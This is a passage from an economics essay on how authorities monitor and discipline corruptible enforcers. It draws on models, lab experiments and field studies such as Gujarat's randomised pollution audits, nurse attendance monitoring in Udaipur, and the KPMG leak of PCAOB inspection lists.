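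In the paper's numerical example, the official gains 5 from corruption, and he loses 10 from an investigation if he is corrupt and nothing if he is honest. The best policy is to investigate 50% of accusations and about 5.2% of all-clears. If he is corrupt and the clerk accuses him, he expects to lose 5, which cancels his gain. To silence her, he has to threaten a punishment, and he would lose about 87 if he carried it out. The authorities would still investigate him 5.2% of the time, and he would lose about 97 in total each time they did, so his expected loss would be about 5. He therefore gains nothing from corruption whether or not he silences her. If the authorities investigated only 1% of all-clears, he would lose less than 1 on average by silencing her, and he would take the bribes.

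If the authorities investigated every accusation instead of half, an investigation would point more clearly to the clerk, so they would have to investigate about 5.4% of all-clears to deter corruption. Since nobody is corrupt under the best policy, the extra investigations would fall on honest officials. The difference is small in this example, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that a government may prefer to act on every accusation so that nobody suspects it of protecting the corrupt.

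Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with a British case. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated the accounts of public companies only after a complaint. It then began to investigate some companies every year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. A company's own auditor is well placed to notice false accounts but risks losing a client by reporting them. Under the new policy, an investigation no longer exposed the auditor as the source of a complaint. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only a "suggestive anecdote". The new investigations may also have encouraged complaints by making the panel better known.

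Hiding an informant's identity from the official he accuses protects honest informants, but it also protects those who lie. Some monitors would like to see an honest official investigated, and the official cannot deter false accusations if he cannot tell who made them. A lack of accusations also does not show that officials are honest, because they may have frightened their clerks into silence.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that the authorities can still learn something by raising both rates of investigation in the same proportion. Suppose they investigate 20% of accusations and 4% of all-clears, then double both rates. An investigation reveals as much about the clerk's message as it did before, so in the model her message changes only if the official's conduct changes. If the share of offices with accusations falls from 40% to 15%, at least 25% of officials must have stopped being corrupt.

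An organisation can also create doubt about who complained by altering its records. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. For a randomly chosen group of workers, the survey system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it. After correcting for the automatic complaints, the researchers found that reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and reports of threats by 45% from 9.9%. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the names of workers' teams had a significant effect. The researchers could not observe harassment directly, so some of the additional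 reports may have been false. In laboratory experiments, Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, also found that automatic complaints worked better than direct questions.

The drawback is that individual complaints become weak evidence. Suppose the system turns 20% of all answers into complaints, and 5% of workers want to complain. Out of 100 workers, the company will then record about 24 complaints, only five of them from workers who meant to complain. It can work out that about 5% of its workers want to complain, but it cannot fairly dismiss a supervisor because of a single record. Waiting for a second complaint would not solve the problem, because only 8% of teams with a victim of sexual harassment had a second victim, by Boudreau and colleagues' estimate.

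## Laboratory experiments with corruptible punishers

Hurwicz expected elections to discipline officials, and Becker and Stigler expected high pay to do so. Researchers can test parts of these predictions by giving volunteers money they can embezzle, appointing other volunteers to stop them, and changing one rule at a time.

### Elected and appointed monitors

In *Transparency, wages, and the separation of powers* (Azfar and Nelson, 2007), volunteers played presidents, who could hide corrupt gains, and law enforcement officers, who could expose them. Officers elected directly by voters worked harder to expose corruption than appointed ones. Corruption fell when officials earned higher wages and when corrupt gains were harder to hide. Voters rarely re-elected a president whom an officer had exposed, but they also tended to choose presidents who had simply been lucky.

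Barr, Lindelow and Serneels (2003), in *To Serve the Community or Oneself*, designed a similar game for Ethiopian nursing students. Many would later work in clinics from which, according to health workers, staff often took drugs and equipment. They ran sixteen sessions, each with eight students and twelve rounds. In each round, one student played the health worker. She rolled a die in private and received that number of valuable tiles, mixed with worthless ones. She put six tiles of her choice in a bag for the six community members and kept the rest. A valuable tile was worth 60 birr to a community member who drew it, and 40 birr to the health worker if she kept it without being caught.

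The eighth student was the monitor. He received 60 birr and could pay 5 birr per tile to turn over up to four of the tiles the health worker had kept. If he found a valuable one, she lost everything she had stolen and could not be the health worker in the next round. In half of the sessions, a die roll determined the monitor. In the other half, the community members chose between the current monitor and a randomly drawn rival before each new round.

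| | Tiles the monitor turned over | Valuable tiles the health worker kept |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen monitor | 0.72 | 1.96 |
| Elected monitor | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| Health worker earns 20 birr | 1.04 | 1.90 |
| Health worker earns 60 birr | 1.52 | 1.33 |

Electing the monitors more than doubled their effort and cut theft by about a third. Voters favoured monitors who had turned over more tiles, whether or not they had found anything. An elected monitor also had a financial reason to keep the post, because a community member could expect only about 22 birr from the bag. The elections therefore worked much like Becker and Stigler's reward for honesty, with voters in the role of the employer.

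This supports Hurwicz's idea of voters as the top guardians, but the conditions were favourable because the voters sat around a table and counted the tiles as the monitor turned them over. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results how much harder it might be for community representatives to monitor professionals in a real clinic.

Raising the health worker's pay helped less than electing the monitor. Tripling her wage reduced theft by 30%, and part of that reduction may have come from the monitors, who inspected more when she was well paid. The raise cost 40 birr a round and left the community with about 0.57 additional valuable tiles, worth 34 birr. Electing the monitor left it with about 0.69 additional tiles, worth 41 birr, and cost the monitor less than 6 birr in extra inspections.

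Randomly chosen monitors had almost nothing to gain by inspecting. They most often turned over no tiles, but the average was 0.72, so some of them paid to inspect anyway, as Hurwicz's intervenors would. The experiment didn't test Juvenal's worry that guards can be bribed, because the health worker had no way to offer monitors a share.

### Leaders who can take bribes

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna 2018) describes an experiment, published in 2017 by Muthukrishna and three colleagues, in which the punisher could take bribes. The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. In each round, every player received ten points and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to every player, depending on the group, so contributing a point raised the group's total earnings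 but lowered the contributor's own. One player was chosen at random each round as leader and could spend tax money on punishing the others.

In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader could accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing. A leader gained one point from a one-point bribe but only 0.3 or 0.6 from a one-point contribution, so he did better by punishing players who didn't bribe him than by punishing players who didn't contribute.

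Allowing bribery reduced contributions by 25%, or 1.4 points per player in each round. Some groups had a strong leader, who could take three points from a player for each point of tax money spent on punishment, and others had a weak leader, who could take only one. Strong leaders' odds of accepting bribes were about twice those of weak leaders. When the pool paid little and bribery was impossible, strong leaders raised contributions, but when bribery was possible they used their power to enrich themselves. Giving an enforcer more power can therefore make matters worse if he can sell his decisions, as the traffic police managers in Kinshasa did.

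The researchers tried three remedies. Partial transparency showed everyone how much the leader had contributed. Full transparency also showed every contribution and bribe, without names, and the leader's response to each. Forced investment made the leader put all ten of his points into the pool. The table gives changes in contributions, measured in standard deviations of about 3.3 points. The first column compares the bribery game with the game without bribery, and the other columns compare each remedy with the bribery game.

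| | Bribery allowed | Partial transparency | Full transparency | Forced investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 | +0.36 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

When the return was low, full transparency almost undid the damage in groups with strong leaders but did nothing in groups with weak leaders, where the other two remedies backfired. Muthukrishna and his colleagues suggest that the groups with weak leaders had only one equilibrium, with bribes and low contributions, so transparency only confirmed to players that contributing was foolish. Myerson's elder also could not help in a game with only one equilibrium.

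Players who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more likely to accept bribes as leaders, once the researchers controlled for family origin. Players whose families came from such countries were less likely to accept them. Their parents may have left because they disliked corruption, or the players may have been resisting a stereotype. The data can't separate these explanations.

The researchers asked 194 of the participants which version of the game they would choose to live in. Most wanted transparency, but most also wanted to let players offer bribes and leaders accept them. Hurwicz's solution of an aroused public depends on voters who want the rule enforced, and many of these players apparently did not want that.

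Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about real bribery. A leader could not accept a player's bribe and then punish him anyway, so a player whose bribe was accepted was always safe. Each leader also served for only one round, so he had no reputation to protect and nobody could remove him. The experiment therefore tests a guardian whom nobody oversees. The researchers also warn against applying the results of forced investment to large societies, because the leader's ten points are a large part of the pool in a group of four.

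### Punishers who profit from punishing

An enforcer can also abuse his power by punishing too much, as Myerson's ruler was tempted to do. Xiao and Tan, in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, studied this temptation in a game where a sender could lie to a receiver, and a third player saw whether the sender had lied and could punish him. When the third players could profit from punishing, most punished honest senders as well as liars. Requiring them to explain their decisions made this less common.

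Such abuse also changes how people interpret punishment. A fine normally signals disapproval as well as costing money. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when people knew the enforcer could earn money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and it had much less influence on behaviour. In an online discussion of the paper, Xiao left open whether enforcers who seek other rewards would have the same effect.

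Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (*Norm-Signalling Punishment*, 2022) studied a related motive with 883 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three. One player, the agent, chose between a communal project that paid everyone £8 and an exclusive project that paid £12 each to himself and one other player and £6 to the third. Before he chose, another player, the principal, could impose a £2 fee on the two people who would gain from the exclusive project. The agent still earned £10 from the exclusive project after the fee, so the fee could not change a purely selfish person's choice.

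In one version, the exclusive project left out the principal, so the fee served his own interests. In the other, it left out a bystander, and the principal had to pay the fee too. The table gives the share of agents who chose the communal project.

| | Without the fee | With the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Fee protects the principal | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Fee protects a bystander | 38.5% | 55.4% |

A self-serving fee had almost no overall effect, because it led some agents to choose the communal project but provoked others into abandoning it. About 13% of agents chose the communal project without the fee but switched to the exclusive one when the principal imposed the fee. When the fee protected a bystander, only 4% made this switch. Other participants judged the exclusive project more leniently after a self-serving fee than when there was no fee.

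Nosenzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the principal's motive. But a principal who protected the bystander also gave up £2 if the agent chose the exclusive project, and this sacrifice may have impressed agents as much as the motive did. Part of the gap comes from the lower starting point, since without a fee fewer agents chose the communal project when the bystander was at risk.

The results add an objection to the proposal to let enforcers keep the fines they collect, because people may stop treating such fines as evidence of wrongdoing.

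### Punishing the punishers

Groups without a leader can also let members punish each other. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, studied groups sharing a resource that each member was tempted to overuse. When members could fine each other but not talk, the cost of the fines consumed much of the benefit. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines did far better. Because players paid to impose fines, the experiment tested whether people would punish at their own expense, not whether they would resist abusing that power for profit.

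Hurwicz's circle of guards and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's hierarchy both add a second layer of punishment for anyone who fails to carry out the first. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) gave players this second layer in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*. Some players used it to punish people who had failed to fine free riders, which raised contributions. But players also used it to take revenge on those who had fined them, which lowered contributions by more.

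The models do not predict revenge by punished players because their players care only about future payoffs, and revenge on a stranger usually brings none. A second layer of punishment is therefore more likely to stabilise cooperation if the person just fined cannot control it. Experiments in which the whole group could judge earlier punishments have had better results than those in which only the punished player could respond. This supports Myerson's argument that the members of a ruling group should hear cases together.

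Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) extended the research to outsiders who punish other people's violations, a role closer to an inspector's. They compared groups in India and the United Kingdom, with and without the option to punish a fellow enforcer. In both countries, the outsiders punished violations strongly. The problem was that each outsider could leave the punishing to the others, which is the neglect in Hurwicz's circle rather than the bribery.

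### An announcement with no penalty behind it

Mailath and colleagues treated a law as a message that matters because it changes what people expect of one another. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested whether a message alone can settle a conflict. Of the 103 American students in the experiment, eight served as leaders and the rest played about nine rounds of a game much like that of Myerson's herders, each round against a different anonymous opponent. If one player claimed and the other yielded, the first gained $2 and the second got nothing. If both yielded, each gained $1, and if both claimed, each lost $1.

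Before each round, some groups received a public message that recommended who should claim and who should yield. All players knew they were free to ignore it.

| Source of the message | Share of choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| A spinner | 65% |
| A leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| A leader chosen for his score in a politics quiz | 76% |

In groups that received no message, choices matched the message given to other groups about half the time, as expected by chance. Even a spinner's recommendation shifted play, although everyone could see that it was arbitrary. The leader with the best quiz score had significantly more influence than the spinner, but not detectably more than a leader chosen by lot. The message had about the same effect on players told to claim as on those told to yield. Players also rated opponents who followed the message as fairer.

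This is good evidence that an announcement can coordinate people whose interests conflict. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because the game had no official who had to fine anyone. Compliance was also far from complete. If the two players in a pair decided independently, the 76% rate means both followed the leader only about 58% of the time. A judge who needs a policeman, a prosecutor and a jailer to all act on his ruling would need a higher rate.

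### Small stakes and short games

Participants in these experiments did not risk a pension, a prison sentence or a friend's career, but the sums were not always trivial. In Ethiopia, 60 birr was 10% to 15% of a public nurse's basic monthly earnings, although the researchers paid each student for only one of the twelve rounds. Nosenzo and colleagues paid game earnings to only one participant in twenty, and McAdams and Nadler's players earned an average of $7 on top of a $10 attendance fee.

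The length of the games matters at least as much. In Becker and Stigler's model, an inspector stays honest to protect twenty years of extra pay, and in Myerson's, a governor accepts a trial because she has years of credit to lose. Experiments that last an hour or two may therefore understate how well a valuable career deters abuse. They may also understate how stable corruption is, since corruption can also depend on repeated dealings.

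The experiments also studied bribery and the risk of losing office separately, though real officials face both at once. The elected monitors in Ethiopia could not take bribes, and the leaders in Canada had no lasting posts to lose. An elected sheriff, for example, can take bribes and spend some of the money on his next campaign.

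## Field studies of auditors and inspectors

A working auditor may depend on the same clients for years, while a laboratory game lasts only an hour or two. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured the effect of this dependence by ending it for some industrial plants but not others.

### Auditors chosen by the polluter

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the research, traces Gujarat's audit system to a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. The auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

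Each plant chose its own auditor and paid him directly. A plant that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the next year, so auditors gained from a reputation for leniency. They had this incentive even though they had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) before the experiment that a report could cost as little as $200. Plants paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and reviewed them only cursorily. The plants then asked the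 High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring them, but the court refused.

### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half of the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
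| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about $480 on average | A central pool pays a flat $900 |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of them, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit |

The repeated measurements are called back-checks. College staff measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The colleges could not audit these plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen. Pollution in Gujarat already varied enough that an auditor had to measure it to know what a back-check would find, whereas Rahman's restaurant owner had to create that uncertainty by secretly taking money from her own till.

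In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor by comparing their readings with the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. Because the score summarised all of an auditor's checked readings, it was better for detecting auditors who invented numbers at every plant than those who misreported to help a single plant.

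Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of ordinary plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of the ordinary plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a plant's smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. For most plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which would make the plants look neither dirty nor suspiciously clean.

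| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings at ordinary plants falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut this rate by about 80%. Some auditors still misreported under the reform, since readings just below the limit remained far more common in the audits than in the back-checks.

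Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported higher pollution at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones, so the improvement cannot have come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme. These firms told the truth more often when it was in their interest, unlike Hurwicz's intervenors, who would have told it under either system.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which was only just significant.

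The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected the regulator to act on the results.

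### Which change mattered

The researchers applied the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors had received higher pay without back-checks, they could have kept the money and carried on as before, or passed some of it back to the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment alone would not have helped if the fee had been too low to pay for measurements.

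Becker and Stigler would expect the higher fee to make auditors afraid of losing their work, but this effect seems to have been small. The reform paid an auditor about $420 more per plant than the ordinary price. If he had previously invented his readings, travelling to the plant and taking real samples cost him about $520 more. On average, then, the fee let auditors afford to do honest work but did not make it more profitable than the old fraud. The experiment also lasted only two years, so auditors had little future income from it to protect.

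There is better evidence for the accuracy bonus, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, but not at the ordinary plants. But auditors also learned around then how their first year's work had scored in the back-checks, and this may have frightened them into reporting more accurately even without a bonus.

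The back-checks also seem to have had an effect of their own. When the colleges began checking ordinary plants, firms that had just been checked at one became more accurate at other ordinary plants, where accuracy earned them nothing extra. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

### What survived of the reform

The regulator's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but the audit system rested on a court order, so the High Court also had to approve them, which it did in 2015. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. J-PAL is a research network to which the researchers belong. According to its *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigned the auditors, so neither they nor the regulators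 could influence who audited a particular plant.

3ie found that in 2019 the regulator had introduced random assignment and fixed fees, but not the double-checking. Its officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, prevented the double-checking, though no official gave a reason.

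The regulator thus dropped the back-checks, which were the part of the reform used to monitor auditors. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to the one the software assigns. The experiment cannot show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without back-checks, and the researchers' argument gives reason to doubt that they work well.

India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the scheme in 2022. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. CAG found mismatches between sources of data on the same units' emissions. The regulator had not challenged auditors over missing information, and the public could not read the reports. The state government had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, leaving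 505, although the number of permits the regulator had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. Many of the 26 units were large, such as refineries and power stations, so it is unclear from these findings whether auditors of the smaller plants in the experiment went back to their old habits.

Random assignment has lasted longer. The regulator was still using it for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), and A.D. Patel Institute of Technology's *Environment Audit Cell* lists the college as a recognised auditor under the scheme for 2026–27. In August 2025, the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India that also provide for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). A legal commentary,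 Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in who holds authority, which could damage the auditors' credibility.

### Nurses whose superiors excused them

The auditor was the weak point in Gujarat, but in the Udaipur district of neighbouring Rajasthan the monitor did its job and the officials above it defeated the scheme.

A survey in 2002–03 found the district's rural health centres closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how a local charity, Seva Mandir, agreed with the government to monitor attendance at randomly chosen centres. Nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof machine that recorded the date and time. The district's chief health officer announced that a nurse who missed more than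 half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for her absences. If this happened in a second month, she would be suspended.

The researchers measured attendance through their own surprise visits. The results below are for centres with one nurse, where Seva Mandir monitored attendance on Mondays.

| Nurse present on Mondays | Monitored centres | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
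| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

By July 2007, the monitored nurses came to work on only about a quarter of Mondays, less often than the unmonitored nurses. In centres with two nurses, where Seva Mandir monitored the one on a yearly contract, the improvement lasted longer but had also disappeared by then.

Some nurses broke the machines, and a few machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. The larger problem was "exempt days", on which a nurse had permission to work elsewhere. Her supervisors at a larger health centre had to confirm these days, and they also controlled the deductions from her pay. Actual attendance fell, but recorded absences did not rise, because more days were recorded as exempt days or machine failures. The nurses reported more surveys and immunisation work in the villages, where nobody could tell whether they had done it. Official meetings had not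 become more frequent. The supervisors refused to show the researchers their own lists of exempt days.

Seva Mandir sent the chief health officer graphs of the increase, so he had the information. Banerjee and colleagues think that he and his doctors faced complaints from the nurses but could not openly refuse a plan backed by the head of the district. Granting excuses satisfied the nurses and left the rules intact on paper, which gave the head of the district no grounds for disciplining anyone. The randomised comparison establishes that the scheme stopped working, but the researchers inferred the officials' motives from the records.

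Seva Mandir had earlier halved teacher absence in its own schools by strictly monitoring attendance. It employed the teachers and could act on its attendance records. In the health centres, it could only pass the records on to people who preferred not to act.

The villagers did not become the aroused public that Hurwicz described, either. Patient numbers did not rise even when more nurses came to work. Many villagers had already turned to private healers, and they distrusted the nurses, suspecting that they only wanted to sterilise them. A villager who did want a better service had to persuade a state legislator who represented many other villages with other demands. The officials therefore had little to fear from villagers when they let the nurses stay at home.

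### Watching the inspectors in Punjab

In Pakistan's Punjab province, the government gave its health inspectors a smartphone app that sent data on rural clinics to senior officials, which also made the inspectors' own work easier to track. *Data and policy decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) found that inspections were 104% more frequent after six months. After a year they were only 44% more frequent, and that difference could have been due to chance. There was no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved staff attendance overall.

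In a further test reported by Callen and colleagues, the senior officials' screens highlighted clinics that performed badly, and doctors' attendance at those clinics rose by 75%. Some officials evidently acted on a warning once it was hard to overlook, unlike the health officer in Udaipur, who did not act on his graphs.

*The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence* (Callen, Berman and colleagues, 2013), an earlier brief on the Punjab study, suggests why inspections alone achieved so little. It reports that health workers relied on local politicians for desirable posts and for protection afterwards. Even if an inspector records every absence of a doctor with such a patron, the doctor may be unaffected.

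### Inspecting the auditors of American companies

American companies choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them, much as Gujarat's plants did. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed these firms under a private, non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. As Duflo and colleagues note, the board decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines. It also inspects a selection of each firm's audits, and these inspections serve as a permanent version of Gujarat's back-checks.

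Congress did not change who pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the act did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor in every audit market they knew of.

Inspections seem to make auditors more careful. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some worked in countries that let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect them, and others in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported weaknesses in its financial controls more often. But countries chose whether to allow inspections,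 so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

The inspections also gave accounting firms a reason to corrupt the inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had performed poorly in them. In 2015 it hired former employees of the board, who obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Later lists came partly from an employee still at the board who, according to the authorities, was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to review and improve the audit files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported being warned about an inspection. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In June 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million because it had used the stolen lists and its auditors had cheated on internal training exams.

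The board can judge a firm's other audits from a sample only if the firm cannot predict the sample. Suppose a firm conducts 100 audits and the board will inspect ten. If the firm knows which ten, it can perfect those files, neglect the other ninety and still receive an excellent report. The leak therefore did more damage than a bribe to overlook one bad audit would have. It also shows a weakness in Becker and Stigler's remedy, because a good salary at the board deters an inspector only if he values it more than the job he hopes to get from the firm he inspects.

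The board's chosen method did not uncover the scheme, because an inspector who finds a file in good order cannot tell whether someone tidied it the week before. Duflo and colleagues raise a similar worry that the colleges doing the back-checks in Gujarat might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### The authority above the inspectors

In each case, those under inspection could offer something to the people responsible for inspecting or punishing them. Plants offered auditors fees, nurses could stop complaining to their superiors, and KPMG could offer a job. A dispute over who controls a powerful organisation involves the same temptations. An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a textile plant in Surat that hires its own.

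But all of these schemes operated under a state whose authority no one involved contested. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits had their utilities cut off at least once. None of those plants could overrule the High Court, and KPMG could not dismiss the prosecutors. Even the health officials in Udaipur undermined their scheme quietly, because openly defying the head of the district would have been risky.

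In a struggle for control, the parties disagree about who is entitled to give orders. If two groups of directors each claim to be a company's lawful board, each can draw an auditor at random from its own list, pay him from its own fund, send someone to repeat his work, and reject the other auditor's findings. Gujarat's reform could help only after a court decided which group was the board, and only if the losing group, the company's staff and the police accepted the decision.

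## Historical institutions that tried to bind their own enforcers

Gujarat's auditors worked under a High Court whose authority nobody disputed. Economists have modelled two medieval institutions as having no such authority above them. In one model, a judge at a trade fair settles merchants' disputes but cannot seize their goods. In the other, the rival clans of Genoa hire an outsider to keep the peace and must prevent him from taking the city for himself.

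### A judge without police

The fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, so a cloth seller could send a buyer inferior cloth and never meet him again.

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that merchants could deter such cheating without a judge if everyone knew how everyone else had behaved. Whoever met the cheat next would punish him, even if the two had never traded. But in a large community this knowledge is hard to gather, and a merchant who gathers it mostly protects other people. If nobody knows his partner's past and no two merchants meet twice, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat.

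In their model, a judge solves this problem by selling information as well as hearing disputes. The table uses invented amounts to show what happens at each fair.

| Step | What happens | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Each trader asks the judge whether his partner has an unpaid judgment | Costs 20 |
| Trade | Each trader deals honestly or cheats | 100 each if both are honest; a cheat gains 200 from an honest partner, who loses 150 |
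| Appeal | A cheated trader may bring a case, but only if he made a query | Costs 30 |
| Judgment | The judge establishes the truth and awards damages | 150 |
| Payment | The cheat pays or refuses | 150 from the cheat to his victim |
| Record | The judge records any unpaid judgment | |

An honest trader earns 100 − 20 = 80 at each fair. If he gives each fair three quarters of the weight of the one before, his future trade is worth 80 × 0.75/0.25 = 240. If a cheat lost his case and refused to pay the 150 in damages, the judge would report the debt to everyone who asked, and nobody would trade with him. He would save 150 but lose 240, so he pays. His victim expects this and is willing to spend 30 on an appeal. Cheating brings a merchant only 100 more than an honest deal, which is less than the damages, so he is better off being honest.

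The traders also have a reason to buy the information. A trader who makes no query cannot appeal, so his partner will cheat him. A trader loses nothing by refusing to deal with a debtor, because he expects the debtor to cheat. The traders can withdraw cooperation from the offender alone, which the villagers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model cannot do.

If honest trade is worth 1, the arrangement is an equilibrium when

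δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(J) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(C)].

In this model, δ is the weight a trader puts on the next fair, Q is the price of a query, α is what a cheat gets from an honest partner, C is the cost of an appeal and J is the damages. Paying the damages costs the cheat *f*(J), which may be more than his victim receives. Damages have to be high enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but low enough that the cheat will pay. If half of any payment were lost before it reached the victim, damages of 150 would cost the cheat 300, and he would rather give up trading. The judge could then award at most 120.

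### When the judge wants a bribe

Milgrom and colleagues first assume that the judge is honest. They then let him demand a bribe from a merchant with a clean record and threaten to report a false debt if the merchant refuses. If nothing commits the judge to carrying out the threat, the merchant can ignore it. They study the harder case, in which the judge is sure to carry it out.

The merchant may still refuse, because he expects that one payment will lead to a demand at every later fair. The judge would then take all his future profits, so a merchant who pays has no reason to protect his good name. His best plan would be to cheat his partner at this fair and ignore the judgment. He would gain 200 − 20 = 180, minus the bribe. If he refuses the demand and misses this fair, he keeps future trade worth 240, so he refuses even a small bribe. Milgrom and colleagues' condition for this can be written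 as

α − Q ≤ δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ).

The judge gets no bribe and loses the fee for the query, so he does better not to ask.

This condition can fail even where an honest judge could deter cheating. If merchants weighted the next fair at only 60% of the present one, their future trade would be worth 120. Damages between 100 and 120 would still deter cheating, but a merchant would now pay an extorting judge any bribe below 60.

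A merchant with an unpaid judgment may offer the judge a bribe to conceal it. A clean report would let him cheat his next partner and gain 180, so he can afford to offer a lot. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and they leave it unsolved.

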